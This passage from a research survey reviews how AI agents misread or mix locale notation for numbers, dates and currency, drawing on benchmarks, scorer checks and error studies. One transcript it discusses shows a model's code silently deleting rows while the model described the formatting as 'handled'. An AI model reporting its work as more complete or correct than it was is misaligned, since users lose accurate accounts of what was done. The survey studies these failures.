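In October 2026, Chen published a set of eight such checks, developed on the scorer of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Yano and colleagues adapted. Three use known answers. A run that accomplishes nothing has to fail, even if the agent recites the required output. The reference solution has to pass. The scorer also has to accept a permitted alternative spelling of a required answer, which for a locale test would include 1.250,00 as well as 1,250.00. The other five check that scoring has no side effects, for instance that it leaves the database unchanged and gives the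 same verdict when repeated.

τ-bench's scorer works out the correct end state by running the reference solution in the same database the agent used, and it doesn't undo the changes. The benchmark's own program avoids this problem by recording the agent's result first. Chen's program scored each run again after it had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution's changes, so it compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check.

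After Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the success rate over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, and Qwen3.7-Plus rose from second to first. In a locale test, a fault like this would make almost every source and follow-up run pass, so the agent would seem unaffected by changes in notation.

Chen also tested the checks by inserting faults into scorers. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, applies it to agents. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faulty scorers whose behaviour differed measurably from the original, including one that accepted only a single exact spelling. The three they missed all hid an error that occurred during scoring.

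None of the eight checks caught a scorer that was too lenient with numbers. τ-bench accepts a reply if the required number appears anywhere in it, even inside a longer number, so 12500 passes where the key requires 1250. Chen's checks include alternative spellings that should pass but no near misses that should fail. A locale test needs both, because many locale mistakes have the right digits but a separator in the wrong place.

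## How often agents misread or mix conventions

Nobody yet knows how often agents misread local conventions, because no published study seems to change number, date, unit and currency notation one at a time in an agent's task and compare the end states. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which notation is one of several changes or faults. In one study, most agents handled new formats almost perfectly, but in another, agents that could run code lost 27 percentage points of accuracy on average when some cells in a table were written differently from the rest.

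### New formats with little effect

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. τ-bench checks the end state, so booking a flight on the wrong day counts as a failure.

For the follow-up runs, the researchers changed the format of the data and tools at what they call medium intensity. That setting combines several kinds of change:

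| Kind of change | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:00:00 | 2:00 PM |
| Date | 2024-01-15 | January 15, 2024 |
| Status | confirmed | CONFIRMED |
| Field name | flight_number | flightNumber |
| Structure | The tool returns the flight's details directly | The tool wraps the details in an extra layer |

In GAIA, the changes also altered the question itself, for example by removing capital letters and adding "please" and "thank you". In the airline tasks, the agent had to use new names for the tools' inputs. The software translated these names back before running each call, so the database worked as before.

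Most models kept nearly all of their original success rate in the airline tasks, and success rates on GAIA also dropped little. Casual rewording with typos and abbreviations had more varied effects, and several models lost much of their accuracy on GAIA. A locale test should therefore change the notation without changing the wording of the request.

Dates have no separate score, but a large weakness with the tested date formats would probably have shown up in the combined result. The result is weak evidence about other conventions because the changes mostly moved towards American notation, which models handle best, and none of those listed introduced a decimal comma, a different unit or another currency.

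The test is also too small to detect occasional errors. Suppose an agent solves 20 of the 26 airline tasks, then fails one of those 20 because it misreads a date. It keeps 95% of its original success rate, which looks close to perfect, but one misread date in 20 would be a serious problem for a company that processes thousands of invoices.

### Mixed formats in one column

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a few cells break the format of their column. A column of weights might contain "22 lbs", "22 pounds" and "weight = 22", which all mean the same thing. The benchmark has 53 questions about real data, such as taxi trips, nurses' pay and film budgets. Other versions of the tables contain missing values, placeholders such as 9999, implausibly extreme values or entries that contradict each other.

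The benchmark calculates the correct answer as follows:

1. A program takes a clean table and a question, Q, and produces two new tables. The altered table contains the fault, and the recovered table, Tᵣ, corrects it.
2. A second program, f, calculates the answer from the recovered table: A = f(Q, Tᵣ).
3. The agent sees only the altered table and passes if its answer matches A.

The researchers use a recovered table because some faults destroy information. If a value is missing and can't be inferred from the rest of the table, the recovered table omits that row, which may change the correct answer. A formatting fault destroys no information, so the correct answer should be the same as for the clean table. In locale testing terms, this is an invariance relation.

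For example, three taxi fares of 18.50, 25.00 and 28.75 dollars add up to 72.25 dollars. The total is the same if the first fare appears as "$18.50" in the altered table, but an agent that skips that cell because it contains a symbol gets 53.75.

The alterations affect at least one cell and at most 10% of the rows. They always matter to the question, because a program that ignores them either crashes or gets the wrong answer. The table shows how accurate the models were when they could only read the table and when they could also run Python code:

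| Model | Reading, clean | Reading, mixed formats | Code, clean | Code, mixed formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83.0% | 73.6% | 100% | 79.2% |
| o3-mini | 73.6% | 66.0% | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 56.6% | 84.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.0% | 28.3% | 98.1% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.0% | 32.1% | 84.9% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 96.2% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 84.9% | 54.7% |
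| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 39.6% | 22.6% | 88.7% | 47.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.9% | 1.9% | 75.5% | 15.1% |

With code, eight of the nine models did worse on mixed formats. The exception, o3-mini, solved two more questions than with clean tables, which could easily be chance. By contrast, o4-mini solved all 53 questions with clean tables but failed 11 of them with mixed formats, which is unlikely to be chance. If the formats made no difference, the probability of all 11 changes going the same way would be 2/2¹¹, or about 0.1%, by McNemar's test.

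These drops occurred even though the instructions warned every model about inconsistent formatting and gave the weights as an example. Other faults in the data often reduced accuracy more. With code, o4-mini answered 50.9% of questions correctly when values were missing and 41.1% when entries contradicted each other.

The formatting category also includes stray words and inconsistent capital letters, so the scores are not error rates for locale conventions alone. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But the study shows that a model can answer every question about a clean table correctly and still fail a fifth of them when a few cells are formatted differently.

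### Why the results differ

The gap between the two studies remains when their results are put on the same scale. The reliability study divides accuracy after the change by the original accuracy. On that scale, o4-mini would score 0.79 with code and GPT-4.1 would score 0.75, neither of which is close to 1.

Part of the gap probably comes from whether the task depends on the changed value. Gu and colleagues chose cells that affect the answer, while the researchers who ran the airline tasks changed formats throughout, including values the agent may not have needed. For example, an agent can cancel the right booking without using the departure time, so misreading it would do no harm.

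Consistency is another likely reason. If a tool writes all times in the 12-hour format, one rule covers them. In the table benchmark, at least nine rows in ten keep their original format, so a program written for that format works on most of the column and fails on the rest. An agent that checks only the first few rows may miss the exceptions.

A tester could separate these two explanations with three versions of the same ledger: one in the original notation, one with every amount in German notation, and one with only a tenth of the amounts changed to German notation. The answer to the test question would have to depend on the changed amounts. If the agent fails only with the third version, mixing is the problem. If it also fails with the second, it has trouble with German notation itself.

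Labels don't fully explain the results, since "2:00 PM" in the airline example and "22 lbs" in a table both make the new convention clear. A label can even cause a failure, because a program that expects a plain number may reject a cell that contains letters. Neither study focuses on ambiguous strings such as 1.250, so both may underestimate how much trouble those cause.

Model age probably explains only part of the gap. Eight of the 15 models in the reliability study date from May 2025 or earlier, so the small effect of new formats was not limited to the latest models. Two of those eight, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also tested in the table benchmark. Access to code doesn't explain the gap either, since the three models that read clean tables best also did worse on mixed formats when they had no access to code.

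### Does running code solve the problem?

Language models struggle with arithmetic in unfamiliar number formats when they have no tools. Code seems likely to solve this problem, because a program can add a column of any length without arithmetic mistakes. In the table benchmark, accuracy without code fell almost to zero on the largest tables, while accuracy with code hardly changed with table size.

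Using code improved every model's score on mixed formats, raising the average from 33% to 60%. The average on clean tables rose much more, from 38% to 88%, so most of the remaining failures with code came from mishandling the faulty cells. When Gu and colleagues looked only at questions that a model had solved with the clean table, neither reading the table nor using code was consistently better at handling the faults.

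The published transcripts show how an agent's own code can introduce errors. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote pandas code that converted every column to numbers, replaced anything it couldn't convert with a missing value, and then deleted the rows with missing values. Its output described inconsistent formatting as "handled". The code did no harm because this table was clean, but in a ledger it would silently delete any invoice with an amount written as 1.250,00.

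Another transcript shows DeepSeek-V3 calculating the returns on a set of films. To clean the budget column, the model deleted every character except digits and decimal points. The answer was correct, and the researchers present it as a success. But a cell in another column, which the calculation didn't use, read "$10,823,267 2013 adjusted dollars". The same rule would have joined that amount to the year, turning 10.8 million dollars into 108 billion.

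Both kinds of code would go wrong in a ledger with mixed notation. Suppose it lists four invoices for 1,250 euros each, three written as 1250.00 and one as 1.250,00:

| What the program does with 1.250,00 | Total |
|---|---|
| Reads it correctly | 5,000.00 euros |
| Turns it into a missing value and deletes the row | 3,750.00 euros |
| Deletes the comma and reads 1.25 | 3,751.25 euros |

Neither wrong total produces an error message. An agent can avoid both by counting the cells it couldn't convert and checking the original text before deleting characters.

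An agent can also make a mistake after its program has finished. Asked for the average number of nurses employed per state, o4-mini wrote code that produced the correct figure of 52,786, but then recalculated the average in its reasoning and submitted 51,738. That task involved missing data, not notation, but an agent could change an invoice amount in the same way before entering it in a payment form.

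### Wrong values without an error message

Misread notation often produces a normal-looking value with no error message, and agents are much worse at noticing wrong values than explicit errors. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured the difference by interfering with the tools agents used in 24 tasks, including travel booking, trading and file management.

Some faults were explicit errors in which a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected an input whose name had changed. In another condition, the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong result, with a number shifted by 20 to 60%, an item dropped from a list or a field replaced. Another language model, which was not told whether there was a fault, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

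| What the tool returned | Cases | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The last row matters because agents sometimes complain about correct results. If they would have complained about 26.8% of the wrong values anyway, the share d that they really noticed satisfies

0.268 + (1 − 0.268) × d = 0.588

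which gives d = 0.44. The same calculation for explicit errors gives 0.88. These are rough estimates, because an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it counts as having missed it.

A parser that turns 1.250,00 into 1.25 is a tool of this kind, because it reports success but returns a wrong number. The study contains no locale errors, though, so its detection rate doesn't directly apply to them. An amount that is 1,000 times too small should be easier to notice than one that is 40% off. A payment in dollars that should have been converted from euros, or a date with the day and month swapped, could be harder to notice.

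The wrong values rarely changed the end state. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a run without faults 60.4% of the time, while two runs without faults matched 63.3% of the time. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads affects its report but not its actions. Paying an invoice is different, because the agent copies the amount it reads into the payment.

Two simple remedies did not help. Models with reasoning switched on, or trained for it, detected faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than related models without it. When Kraishan told two Claude models to check every tool result, they detected 59.6% of the wrong values, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. The study covers only six models, none of them among the latest.

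Automatic checks look more promising. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a runtime (the software that carries out an agent's steps) that checks many steps before or after they run. The runtime is called RADAR but is unrelated to the table benchmark of the same name. They compared it on 1,054 data analysis tasks with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly reviews its own plans and results.

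DS-STAR delivered a normal-looking but wrong result (a silent error) in 405 tasks, and the new runtime in 289. The number of tasks without any answer also fell, from 84 to 24, so the runtime didn't reduce silent errors by leaving more tasks unanswered. Switching off its checks and their feedback raised silent errors from 289 to 377.

In one task, an agent had to place two top-five lists side by side. DS-STAR combined every entry in the first list with every entry in the second and produced 25 rows. The runtime blocked this step and required the agent to specify how the entries matched. The agent then paired them by rank.

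Another check compares a search term with every value in a column. It rejects a search for "United States" if the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". The same check could catch an agent that searches for "paid" in a German ledger where the column says *bezahlt*. It would not catch an amount of 1.250 that the software has already loaded as 1.25, because 1.25 looks like a valid amount. Catching that error would require comparing the loaded number with the original text.

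Even with the runtime, 27% of tasks ended in a silent error. The most common cause was choosing the wrong data, and none of the study's five error categories is specific to notation or units.

### Unit and date errors among other failures

Error categories for agents built on 2026 models still include conversion and parsing mistakes. In *OGDA*, Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (2026) developed an agent that maps the contents of a large file collection, then writes code to answer questions about the files. They sorted its failures on two benchmarks by main cause. One category, data parsing and cleaning, includes faulty unit conversions, misread dates, and mishandled headers, missing values and duplicates. Answers in the wrong unit fall into a separate category, for results that are right or nearly right in substance.

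Misunderstanding the question was the most common cause of failure on KramaBench, a set of 104 data analysis tasks, and accounted for 32% of failures. Parsing and cleaning mistakes must therefore account for at most 32%, and unit and date mistakes are only some of these.

Newer agents catch some of their own misreadings. One KramaBench question asks for the calcium level in a sediment core at the point where a measure of dust was lowest, with a climate index to break ties. The spreadsheet has several age columns with the same heading. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mistook one of them for the climate index and got 197,141 parts per million. It then noticed the mistake, printed all the headings and reached the correct answer, 207,879. The two figures differ by only 5%, so a user would have had little reason to question the first.

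Each study reports a figure that either mixes locale errors with other problems or leaves them out:

| Study | What it measures | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* | Share of the original success rate that remains after format changes | Dates and times, but also renamed fields and changed structure |
| Gu and colleagues | Accuracy on tables with mixed formats | Units and dates, but also stray words and capital letters |
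| Kraishan | How often agents react to faulty tool results | Shifted numbers, lost items and replaced fields, but no locale errors |
| Yan and colleagues | Number of tasks that end in a silent error | Any silent mistake, mostly in the choice or handling of data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Main cause of each failed task | Unit and date mistakes, grouped with other parsing or answer problems |

In WorldBench, 15.2% of failed runs had values written in the conventions of the wrong setting. This is still the closest published figure to a locale error rate, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur across all tasks because it covers only failed runs.
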